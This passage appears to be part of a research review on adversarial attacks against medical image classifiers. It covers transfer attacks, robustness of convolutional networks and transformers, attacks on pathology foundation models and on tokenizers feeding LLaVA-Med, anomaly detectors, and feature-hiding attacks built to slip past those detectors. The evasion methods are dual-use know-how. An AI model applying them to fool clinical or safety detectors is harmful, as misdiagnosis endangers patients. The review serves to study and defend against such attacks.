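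It is well established that medical classifiers fail under changes too small to see, but it is unclear whether they are more fragile than comparable photograph classifiers. None of these studies ran a fair comparison, which would train the same network design in the same way on medical images and on photographs, with the same number of labels and similar accuracy, and attack both with the same method on the same pixel scale.

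### What a substitute must share with its target

Whether a transfer attack succeeds depends on how much the substitute has in common with the real classifier. Earlier research mostly examined differences in network design. Bortsova and colleagues also varied the training data and the use of ImageNet pretraining, which is common among medical developers because they have few labelled images.

The table shows their results for a pretrained Inception-v3 network. Without an attack, its AUC was about 0.95 on retinal images, 0.77 on chest X-rays and 0.85 on tissue slides. All the attacks used FGSM with the same budget, and all the substitutes had the same training data as the target.

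| Substitute network | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Same design, not pretrained | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Different design, pretrained | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Different design, not pretrained | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

On retinal images, an attack's success depended more on whether the substitute network shared the target's pretraining than on whether it shared the target's design. The two mattered about equally on chest X-rays, and only design mattered on tissue slides, though this varied with the target. When Bortsova and colleagues attacked a pretrained DenseNet-121 on tissue slides, a pretrained substitute of the same design lowered the target's AUC from 0.89 to 0.50, while one without pretraining lowered it only to 0.71, probably because networks with the same starting point keep some of the same fragile patterns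 after retraining.

An outside attacker would rarely have the target's training data. Bortsova and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking a target network using a substitute of the same design, with neither network pretrained. On retinal images, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.29 when both networks were trained on the same data, to 0.54 when the substitute was trained on a different set, and to 0.72 when it was trained on half of that different set. On chest X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.52 and 0.60 under the same three conditions.

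Shared pretraining can make an attack work even when the substitute and the target learn from different data. In one test, the retinal target was trained on a tenth of its usual data and the substitute on a different set. When both were pretrained, FGSM lowered the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.27 and PGD lowered it to 0.08. When neither was, the AUC barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. In the same experiment, the AUC fell much less for chest X-rays (0.68 to 0.53) and tissue slides (0.73 to 0.66). Pretrained ImageNet weights are free to download, so a developer who uses them to train with less data may also be helping attackers build a good substitute.

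An attacker may be able to fool clinical classifiers without using medical images. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, a 2022 paper, used everyday photographs to compute perturbations that each work on many images. The perturbations fooled pretrained classifiers of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

An attack that is stronger in the white-box setting can transfer less well. When transferred between retinal networks that had not been pretrained, FGSM lowered the AUC to 0.29 and PGD only to 0.51, probably because PGD's repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute model used to create it. With three times the perturbation budget, PGD lowered the AUC to 0.07, compared with 0.30 for FGSM.

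The largest recent transfer study, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), gives poor evidence about how easily attacks transfer between working diagnostic models. It tested 3,500 combinations of data set, network, attack and budget, and reports that attacks transferred 72% to 82% of the time between convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, and 91% to 93% of the time between transformers, a newer design. But the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and not retrained on the medical tasks, and the study counted any wrong answer after an attack as a success. Many of those answers may have been wrong before the attack. The success rates also hardly changed when the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, as would be expected if the attacks had caused few of the errors.

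### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks such as ResNet pass small filters across an image and build larger patterns from what they detect. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs on microscope slides of kidney cancer. They trained both to identify three subtypes using slides from 897 patients, then tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. On unaltered slides, the two models performed almost equally, with AUCs of 0.960 for the ResNet and 0.958 for the transformer.

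The transformer withstood projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks better than the ResNet. At three increasing attack budgets, the ResNet's AUC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429, and the transformer's fell to 0.944, 0.908 and 0.827. A second task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, was harder for both models. The ResNet's AUC dropped from 0.782 to 0.380, 0.029 and 0.000, and the transformer again performed significantly better under attack.

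The transformer's gradients were consistently smaller, so a perturbation of the same size raised the loss less. The transformer also placed the cancer subtypes further apart in its feature space, so an attack had to move an image's features further to change the classification.

In tests by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, most attacks at the three main budgets succeeded between three and ten times as often against the ResNet as against the transformer, a smaller gap than their description of transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust" suggests. The largest of those budgets was only 0.0015, which is less than half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded on 64% of image tiles against the ResNet and 61% against the transformer. They considered attacks of that size less relevant because people might notice them, but the doctor who looked for noise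 in their images began to see it only at about 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for the ResNet. The test used one observer and three tiles, so these thresholds are rough, but an attacker could apparently cancel most of the transformer's advantage and remain hard to spot.

The study also shows that size alone is a poor guide to how vulnerable a network is. BiT, a relative of ResNet with more parameters and more pretraining, was easier to fool than the ResNet with some attacks and harder with others. At the largest main budget, for instance, PGD succeeded on 46% of tiles against BiT and 50% against the ResNet. The transformer resisted attacks best despite also having many parameters.

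### Foundation models and image tokenizers

Developers increasingly build on foundation models, large networks pretrained on huge datasets and reused for many tasks. In pathology, the foundation model turns each piece of a slide into features, and a small classifier trained on those features identifies the tissue. Any weakness in the features can affect every program that uses them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, looked for a single noise pattern that would distort the features a model extracts from any slide. They optimised it on one foundation model, UNI2-h, to make the features of an altered image as different as possible from those of the original. Adding the pattern to new images lowered UNI2-h's tissue classification accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from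 guessing among nine types. It also lowered the accuracy of foundation models not used to create it, from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath. An FGSM pattern was much less effective, lowering UNI2-h's accuracy only to 67.2%.

Most such models are transformers, so a transformer design evidently gives little protection against an attack this strong. The pattern could change a pixel by up to 20 grey levels, about fifty times the largest of the main limits used by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, and found that raising the limit did more damage but made the changes easier to see.

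Perturbations made individually for each image reduced accuracy on those images to 0%, but left it at 95.0% when applied to others. The universal pattern worked almost equally well on the images used to make it and on new ones. The effect was weaker on whole slides. Wang and colleagues optimised a pattern against the image-reading part of SlideChat, a program that answers questions about slides, and the program's overall accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell further on some tasks, including predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps to determine treatment, where it dropped from 79.3% to 60.6%.

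Models that combine images with language are also vulnerable. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that standard medical models of this type, fine-tuned to answer questions about scans, performed well on unaltered images but fell to about 25% accuracy on images altered with PGD.

Some of these systems contain an image tokenizer, which converts a picture into a short list of codes from a fixed vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) tested four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. In the baseline test, which attacked the diagnostic classifiers directly, the AUC was 0.00 at every perturbation size, down to a quarter of a grey level. Ordinary classifiers were therefore still failing in the same way eight years after Finlayson and colleagues' experiments.

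The damage from attacks through the tokenizer depended on how the system used the codes. Some systems turn the codes back into an image and classify that. An attack that used the diagnostic labels and changed each pixel by at most one grey level lowered their AUC to 0.013 or less. The same attack left the AUC between 0.74 and 0.78 for systems that classify the codes directly. A second attack used only the tokenizer's published parameters, without labels or access to the classifier, to push the image's internal representation away from its original codes. It hardly affected systems that rebuilt the image, but it lowered the AUC from 0.919 to 0.239 for systems that classified codes from MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images.

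The number of altered codes did not explain the harm. A control attack changed 99% of MedITok's codes but went no further once each code had changed, and the AUC stayed at 0.868. The damaging attack changed about as many codes but moved the underlying numbers roughly twice as far. A tokenizer's output can apparently still convey the diagnosis after nearly all its codes are swapped for close neighbours.

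The same label-free attack worked on LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model that reads images through MedITok. Changing each pixel by at most four grey levels made the model report advanced diabetic disease in a healthy retina and label a malignant skin lesion benign. Only 1% of the answers remained correct, compared with 98% under the control attack. The test covered only 20 images from each collection.

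This study also includes a partly controlled comparison of medical and general training data. UniTok has the same design as MedITok but was trained on general images, and under the label-free attack its AUC fell much less than MedITok's, from 0.907 to 0.721. Both tokenizers were tested on medical images, so the type of image attacked doesn't explain the difference. Loughzali and colleagues call the result suggestive because the tokenizers' training may have differed in other ways.

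### Worst cases and ordinary damage

An adversarial test looks for the most harmful change within a budget. Hospitals more often face blur, poor lighting and uneven staining, which nobody has optimised. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that the chance of an error under changes like these is a more practical measure. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, they define probabilistic robustness as

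$$R(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \Pr(\cdot \mid x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert \le \gamma}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\,\big]$$

Here δ is a random change no larger than γ, drawn from a distribution that describes the expected kind of damage. The expression in brackets is 1 if the classifier *f* still gives the correct diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the share of random changes that leave the diagnosis correct.

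An image can score very well on this measure and still be easy to attack. If ten in every million possible changes cause an error, probabilistic robustness is 99.999%, but an attacker who can use the gradient to find one of those changes will succeed every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested two ResNets on small images of bowel tissue. ResNet-18, the smaller, correctly classified 90.7% of clean images. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% for changes in colour saturation, 66.0% for poor focus and only 40.2% for motion blur. ResNet-50 scored higher for poor focus (72.3%) but barely higher for motion blur (40.7%). These figures are not directly comparable with the near-zero accuracies under PGD, because motion blur may change pixels far more than an attack limited to one grey level, and Zhang and colleagues did not run a worst-case attack of matching size.

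Experiments that match the size of random noise to the size of the attack show that the noise does much less damage. In Loughzali and colleagues' test, random noise with the same limit as the attack changed 75% of the codes that LLaVA-Med received but did not harm its answers. Bortsova and colleagues' shuffled perturbations also did little damage until the limit was large. At three times the usual limit, they lowered the AUC of a retinal DenseNet-121 from 0.84 to 0.66, while the unshuffled attack lowered it to 0.32.

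Models also differ in how well they handle ordinary image damage. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical and general-purpose foundation models on images with 40 kinds of damage. When answering questions about scans, the medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model, lost 54%. This ranking might not hold under attack. MedITok, for example, was the most accurate tokenizer on clean images but the most fragile under the label-free attack. Still, the two kinds of weakness overlap, since Mouton and colleagues' attack-resistant classifiers also did better than ordinary ones on degraded images in four of their five data sets.

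### Research models and products in clinical use

None of these attack experiments tested a product in clinical use. The researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or that others had publicly released, mostly using public data. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues mention two commercial programs that predict cancer survival from slides, and infer from public information that both are probably convolutional networks, but they tested neither. Loughzali and colleagues call LLaVA-Med "deployed", but they attacked a frozen copy of the model outside any clinical system. *MedFM-Robust* tested commercial models, but these were general-purpose, and the tests used ordinary image damage rather than attacks.

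Commercial classifiers could be more or less vulnerable than the ones tested. Developers normally keep a commercial classifier's parameters secret, which rules out the white-box attacks that did the most damage. The product may also resize or compress images before classifying them, which could erase changes smaller than a grey level. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical classifiers start from one of a few pretrained ImageNet networks, and that developers are likely to publish their designs to satisfy reviewers and regulators. Bortsova and colleagues' transfer attacks worked best under those conditions. An attacker may also use an image generator to produce the altered X-ray instead of making small pixel changes, as in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026).

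## Why ordinary attacks stand out to anomaly detectors

Attacks that reduce a medical classifier's accuracy to zero usually shift its features into regions where those of genuine images almost never fall. Most anomaly detectors examine the features or output that a single image produces, though some add noise to the input and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

### Softmax confidence

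The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the highest softmax probability as the score:

$$s(x) = \max_k\, p_k$$

The detector uses only the classifier's final probabilities and flags inputs with low scores. It assumes that a classifier is less sure of unfamiliar inputs than of familiar ones, and the score often does rank them that way. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the score separated those photographs from pictures of other scenes with an AUC of 95%. But the probability itself is misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident, on average, about images of pure random noise. The softmax uses exponentials, so a modest gap between two logits becomes near-certainty.

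An attacker can pass this test by continuing the attack. If the logits are 1.5 for the correct diagnosis and 2.5 for the wrong one, the wrong diagnosis has a probability of 73%, which might look suspiciously low. A few more steps could bring the logits to 0 and 5 and the probability to 99.3%. Finlayson and colleagues' classifiers were more confident about images altered with PGD than about genuine ones.

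With two diagnoses, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, so it discards nearly all the other information in the features. The other detectors use the features directly.

### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how crowded the neighbourhood of an image is. If the classifier assigns image *x* to class *k*, and *X<sub>k</sub>* is the set of training images with that label, the kernel density is

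$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *z* is the list of features in the last inner layer, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how close a training image must be to add much to the sum. An image at distance σ adds 0.37, one at 2σ adds 0.018 and one at 3σ adds only 0.0001. A low sum means that few genuine images with the predicted diagnosis have similar features.

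The method assumes that genuine images of one class lie close together in feature space and that adversarial images fall in the gaps. Feinman and colleagues tracked several handwritten digits through a BIM attack. The density for the correct digit fell while the density for the wrong digit rose, and they usually crossed at about the step where the prediction changed. The method is therefore weakest when an attack lands close to genuine images of the wrong class. It also needs a suitable bandwidth, σ. If σ is too small, even genuine images appear isolated, and if it is too large, every image appears to have many close neighbours.

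### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats a difference of a given size the same way in every feature. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, scaled each difference by how much genuine images vary:

$$M(x) = \min_k\, \big(z(x)-\mu_k\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(z(x)-\mu_k\big)$$

The vector μ*<sub>k</sub>* is the average of the features over the training images of class *k*. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies around its class average and how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 among genuine images, a shift of 5 from the class average adds 25 to the score in the first feature and only 0.25 in the second.

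The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues tested this by assigning each image to the nearest centre, which was about as accurate as using the softmax. They computed the distance at several layers, because early layers often separated abnormal images better than the last layer did, and trained a small model to weight the layers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images, their detector caught 95.8% of adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method.

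### Local intrinsic dimensionality

That earlier method came from Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, which has the same first author as the medical study. It measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number found. On a flat surface the number goes up fourfold, and in a solid volume eightfold. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates that dimension from the distances *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>m</sub>* between an image's features and those of its *m* nearest genuine neighbours:

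$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_m(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose the four nearest neighbours of a genuine image are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those of an adversarial image are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. The formula gives 1.7 for the genuine image and 8.5 for the adversarial one. The adversarial image's value is higher because its neighbours are all about equally far away, with none close by, as happens when a point lies off to the side of the genuine data.

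The assumption is that genuine images occupy a low-dimensional surface within the feature space. An attack may change every pixel independently, so it tends to push the image off that surface and into a region where its neighbours come from several classes. Ma and colleagues computed the score at every layer, using random batches of 100 images to save time, and trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on the resulting scores.

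LID's effectiveness seems to depend on the attacker having computed the adversarial examples on the network under attack. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found it ineffective against examples computed on a different network, as in a transfer attack.

### Uncertainty under dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of features at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Feinman and colleagues left it on after training, ran each image through the network *T* = 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied:

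$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^{\top}\hat{y}_i - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big)$$

Each *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the list of outputs from one run. The formula gives the variance of the outputs, which is the average squared output minus the square of the average output. A high value means the answer depends on which features are switched off. Feinman and colleagues intended this score for adversarial images that end up near genuine ones, where density does not separate the two well. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, points out that the score works only for networks that use dropout.

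The uncertainty score relies on adversarial images lying where the classifier is unsure. A long attack moves them out of that region and deep into the wrong class, where removing a few features no longer changes the classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues ran BIM far past the first wrong answer. Only 4.0% of the altered images had a higher uncertainty than their originals, while 98.8% had a lower density.

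The same reversal explains two results from 2018. Ma and colleagues trained a dropout detector on FGSM examples and tested it on long BIM attacks, where its AUC was 2.65%. When they trained it on the long attacks instead, its AUC rose to 97.32%, so the two figures sum to almost exactly 100%. The detector had learned from FGSM to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack, but for long attacks the sign was low uncertainty.

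On medical images, the dropout score was the least dependable of those that Yao and colleagues tested. On chest X-rays, its AUC was 49.9% against BIM and 49.2% against PGD, no better than guessing, but 98.3% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Yao and colleagues had set that attack to target the typical gap between logits on genuine images, so its images may have stayed closer to the boundary between diagnoses. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their 2023 follow-up the score's AUC was 100% against a version of BIM that adds momentum to its steps.

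### Classifiers trained on features

The remaining approach is to show a second classifier many attacked images and let it learn the difference. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to one of the classifier's inner layers. It takes in that layer's features and gives a probability *q* that the image is adversarial. They made an adversarial copy of every training image, froze the original classifier and trained the detector to minimise the cross-entropy

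$$L_{\text{det}} = -\,a\ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

where *a* is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a genuine one.

This detector needs no theory about the shape of genuine data, but it relies on future attacks resembling the ones in its training set. Metzen and colleagues found that it also caught similar and weaker attacks. Feinman and colleagues objected that nobody knows how much of the range of possible attacks such a training set covers.

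SafetyNet, a related detector, rounds each feature to one of a few levels, which is meant to make the detector harder to attack with gradients. It then trains a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups, on the rounded values. Newer detectors still depend on inner-layer features. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025), for example, refines those features so that genuine and adversarial images form tighter clusters.

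### Detection on three medical tasks

Ma and colleagues tested four detectors on the retinal, chest X-ray and skin classifiers that their attacks had defeated. They attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, trained the detectors on about 80% of the test collection and tested them on the rest. "Features" in the table is a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) trained directly on the 128 features. "Rounded features" is a support vector machine in the style of SafetyNet. The figures are AUCs.

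| Detector | Retina, FGSM | Retina, PGD | X-ray, FGSM | X-ray, PGD | Skin, FGSM | Skin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LID | 94.2% | 99.5% | 78.4% | 95.2% | 64.8% | 92.7% |
| Features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Rounded features | 98.9% | 99.9% | 87.6% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 95.5% |

Kernel density exceeded 99% against every attack, including BIM and Carlini and Wagner's. LID was much weaker against FGSM, at 78% on X-rays and 65% on skin images. FGSM takes only one step, so it may not move the features far enough to change the pattern of distances. Estimates from batches of 100 images are also noisy. The skin results are the least certain because there were at most 107 genuine images to test on.

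A detector trained on the features of FGSM examples recognised the other three attacks with an AUC of 100% on all three tasks, and so did one trained on PGD examples. This result is less impressive than it sounds because Ma and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on the same patients' images and changed only the attack, so the detectors had already seen every genuine image they were tested on.

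They concluded that attacks on medical images are much easier to detect than attacks on everyday photographs, where the same methods often score below 80%. The results that Ma and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 in 2018 support this only in part:

| Detector | FGSM | BIM, stopped at first error | BIM, 50 steps | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 64.9% | 68.4% | 98.7% | 91.4% |
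| Dropout uncertainty | 70.5% | 81.6% | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| LID | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The low detection scores on photographs come from FGSM and from the version of BIM that stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. The medical attacks ran for a fixed number of steps, and detection was also nearly perfect on photographs when BIM ran that way. Detection was harder on photographs partly because the detectors had to accept genuine images with random noise added. FGSM gives the clearest sign of a real difference between photographs and medical images, since kernel density scored 65% against it on CIFAR-10 and at least 99% on all three medical tasks.

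Ma and colleagues suggested that medical classifiers produce simple features that cover only a small part of the image, so even a slight distortion stands out. They also mapped which parts of each image most influenced the prediction. In a photograph of a cat, the attack shifted the most influential area from the ear to the face, still on the cat. In the medical images, it shifted that area from the diseased region to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. These maps show individual examples and don't explain what moves the features of attacked images away from those of genuine images.

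### Why every step pushes the same way

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, derived an explanation from the last layer of the network. Suppose a classifier has two diagnoses, the correct one *y* and the attacker's target *t*. The attack lowers the loss *L* = −ln *p<sub>t</sub>*, and the slope of this loss with respect to each logit has a simple form:

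$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_y} = p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial l_t} = p_t - 1$$

Each feature *z<sub>n</sub>* affects the two logits through its weights *w<sub>ny</sub>* and *w<sub>nt</sub>*. Multiplying each slope by the matching weight and adding the results gives the slope with respect to the feature. The two probabilities add up to one, so *p<sub>y</sub>* equals 1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*, and the expression simplifies:

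$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n} = p_y\,w_{ny} + (p_t-1)\,w_{nt} = (1-p_t)\,(w_{ny}-w_{nt})$$

The weights are fixed after training, so the second bracket stays constant during an attack, and the first bracket is always positive. Each step therefore pushes up every feature with a larger weight for the target than for the correct diagnosis, and pushes down every feature with a smaller one. These directions don't depend on the image, so the attack pushes every patient's features the same way.

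BIM and PGD keep taking steps of the same size even when the classifier is 99.99% certain of the wrong answer. The factor 1 − *p<sub>t</sub>* multiplies every pixel's gradient equally and shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more certain, but both attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which the factor doesn't change.

Suppose, for illustration, that the logit for pneumothorax exceeds the logit for "no finding" by 4 on average in genuine cases of pneumothorax, with a standard deviation of 1. An attack that reaches a gap of 4 gives the wrong diagnosis a probability of 98.2%. Continuing to a gap of 20 raises the probability to 99.9999998%, which would hardly change a confidence detector's score. But a detector based on Mahalanobis distance would flag the attack, because the gap is now 16 standard deviations above the genuine average.

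The derivation describes where the attack pushes the features, but the attacker can change only the pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far each feature moves. Yao and colleagues therefore compared the real changes with the formula and found that features with a larger difference in weights did move further. The changes were also similar from one step of BIM to the next and between different attacks. This similarity helps explain why a detector trained on one attack can recognise others.

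Overshooting is probably not the only cause. With two diagnoses, Carlini and Wagner's attack pushes features in the same fixed direction but stops once the gap reaches κ. Yao and colleagues set κ to the average gap on genuine images, so the classifier's confidence should have been ordinary. Mahalanobis distance still detected the attack with an AUC of 99.8% on retinal images and 100% on X-rays. Patients with a disease probably differ from healthy ones in many related features at once, but pushing features along the weight difference can produce combinations that no genuine image has, even at normal confidence.

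### More than two diagnoses

The result is weaker when the classifier has more labels. The slope then becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n} = \sum_{k\neq t} p_k\,(w_{nk}-w_{nt})$$

The probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>* change during the attack, so the sum can change sign. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.2 for the target and weights of 0.5 and −0.1 for two other diagnoses. The attack lowers the feature while the first of these two diagnoses is more probable, and raises it once the second is. Yao and colleagues showed that the attack is guaranteed to keep raising a feature only if the feature's weight for the target is at least as large as its weight for every other label. By the same reasoning, the attack always lowers a feature whose weight for the target is the smallest. If the weights were unrelated to one another, these two groups would include one feature in five for a classifier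 with ten labels. With two labels, they include every feature.

The number of labels could explain some of the gap between medical images and CIFAR-10, since the medical tasks had two labels and CIFAR-10 has ten. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Yao and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish four causes of bleeding in three-dimensional brain CT scans, and all five detectors they tried on it reached an AUC of 100% against all four attacks.

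### The feature stress test

The derivation applies to photographs as much as to X-rays, so it can't explain why attacks on medical images stand out more. To investigate this, Yao and colleagues measured how far an attack can move the features if it ignores the diagnosis. They ran BIM with a budget of 1/256 but replaced its loss with the average feature value in one layer, which they maximized in one run and minimized in another.

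In the deepest layer measured, the average for retinal images rose from 0.375 to 2.048, more than five times its original value. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose from 0.190 to 0.264, or about 39%. When pushed downwards, the average fell by 74% for retinal images and 22% for CIFAR-10. The difference was smaller in earlier layers, which fits the idea that each layer adds to the distortion from the one before.

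CIFAR-10 is a poor match for retinal photographs, because its pictures have only 32 × 32 pixels and small changes add up to less in a small image. The 2023 version of the test is more convincing, since Yao and colleagues added chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs, and the medical features still moved further. Image size does appear to matter. In a separate test that allowed only extremely small changes, BIM fooled the classifier of brain CT scans more often than the classifiers of two-dimensional images. Halving the scans' resolution in all three dimensions, which left an eighth of the original values, made the classifier much harder to fool.

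Attacks shift the features of medical images in the same way as those of photographs, but medical features shift more easily. Changing pixels by one grey level can move these features well outside the range of genuine images.

### How detection depends on perturbation size

If the attack keeps pushing the features in one direction, a larger budget should move them further out and make detection easier. On CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues found that doubling BIM's budget from 8/256 to 16/256 raised the AUC from 76.4% to 87.5% for kernel density, from 80.8% to 90.3% for LID and from 91.4% to 99.0% for Mahalanobis distance. On chest X-rays, all three already had an AUC of 100% at a budget of 1/256.

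Medical detectors can do much worse than this. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models for Cancer Imaging*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) attacked cancer classifiers for lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. They trained five detectors on BIM examples. Two were neural networks, ResNet and DenseNet, that examined the whole image, and three were simpler classifiers that used features extracted by a DenseNet. The table shows detection accuracy against BIM at budgets of 0.004 and 0.008, which are about one and two grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Half the test images were genuine, so guessing would score 50%.

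| Detector | CT, 0.004 | CT, 0.008 | Mammogram, 0.004 | Mammogram, 0.008 | MRI, 0.004 | MRI, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| DenseNet | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 100% | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6% | 92.3% | 69.8% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 95.3% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9% | 91.4% | 68.7% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| Random forest | 81.2% | 89.1% | 61.7% | 75.9% | 70.9% | 97.9% |

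Every detector did at least as well at the larger budget. Joel and colleagues consider the missed attacks less worrying, because very small perturbations are also less likely to change the diagnosis. But PGD with a budget of 0.004 still lowered the mammogram classifier's accuracy from 76.4% to 23.9%, while the random forest distinguished altered mammograms from unaltered ones with only 67.1% accuracy.

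The smallest change a detector can find also depends on its training. Detectors trained on small perturbations were better at finding small ones. But when the training perturbations were too small, the altered images differed too little from genuine ones for the detector to learn anything.

In tests by Ma and colleagues, a random forest trained on features scored 98.7% or more. The contrast with Joel and colleagues' results may arise because Ma and colleagues used features from the network under attack, while Joel and colleagues attacked a VGG16 and took features from the DenseNet. An attack pushes features in a direction set by the target network's weights, and another network may not respond the same way. LID's failure against transfer attacks is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, a hospital's detector would work better against an attacker who has the hospital's own classifier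 than against one who has to use a substitute.

All of these detection rates also assume an attacker who wants only to change the prediction and so has no reason to avoid extreme features. The features of medical images are easy to make extreme, but an attacker who also aims to keep them close to those of genuine images can do so just as easily.

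## Hiding an attack among genuine features

A feature-hiding attack changes the diagnosis while keeping the network's features close to those of genuine images. It uses the same gradient steps as an ordinary attack, but its objective has an extra term that measures how far the features are from a chosen target. These attacks differ mainly in their choice of target.

### Copying a guide image

The earliest version used a second image. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image *x* and a guide image *g* from another class. They searched for an altered image *x′* with nearly the same features as the guide, without changing any input value by more than ε:

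$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert z(x')-z(g)\rVert^2 \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \max_i |x'_i-x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

In this formula, *z* is the list of features in one chosen layer. The formula contains no label, but the later layers compute the label from these features, so copying the features usually copies the label. In a test on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10 grey levels, the classifier gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and gave none of them the source's label. The guide was not visible in any of the altered images.

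Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the copied features were outliers by fitting a Gaussian model to the features of genuine images near each guide. The copied features fitted this model well, but features from an attack that aimed only to change the label did not fit a similar model around their nearest genuine neighbour. The study predates most of the feature-based detectors described above, which assume that adversarial features are unusual.

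Copying the guide's features worked much better in late layers than in early ones. With the same limit on changes to the image, the distance to them fell to 12% of its original value in the second-to-last layer, but only to about 66% in an early layer. The linear explanation for FGSM does not seem to apply to this attack. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the distance never fell below 80%.

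*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar attack that can aim for any list of feature values, including ones that don't come from a real image.

Yao and colleagues point out that a single guide is a poor target for medical images because patients differ in their anatomy and in the position and shape of any disease. The guide's features reflect one patient's anatomy and disease, and a small perturbation to another image cannot reproduce them in every layer. A detector that examines several layers may therefore find a mismatch in one. Copying features may also be harder when a network has been retrained on a narrow collection of images, as most medical classifiers have been. When Sabour and colleagues tested a photograph network retrained to recognise visual styles, the attack often stopped before the image's features were close to the guide's.

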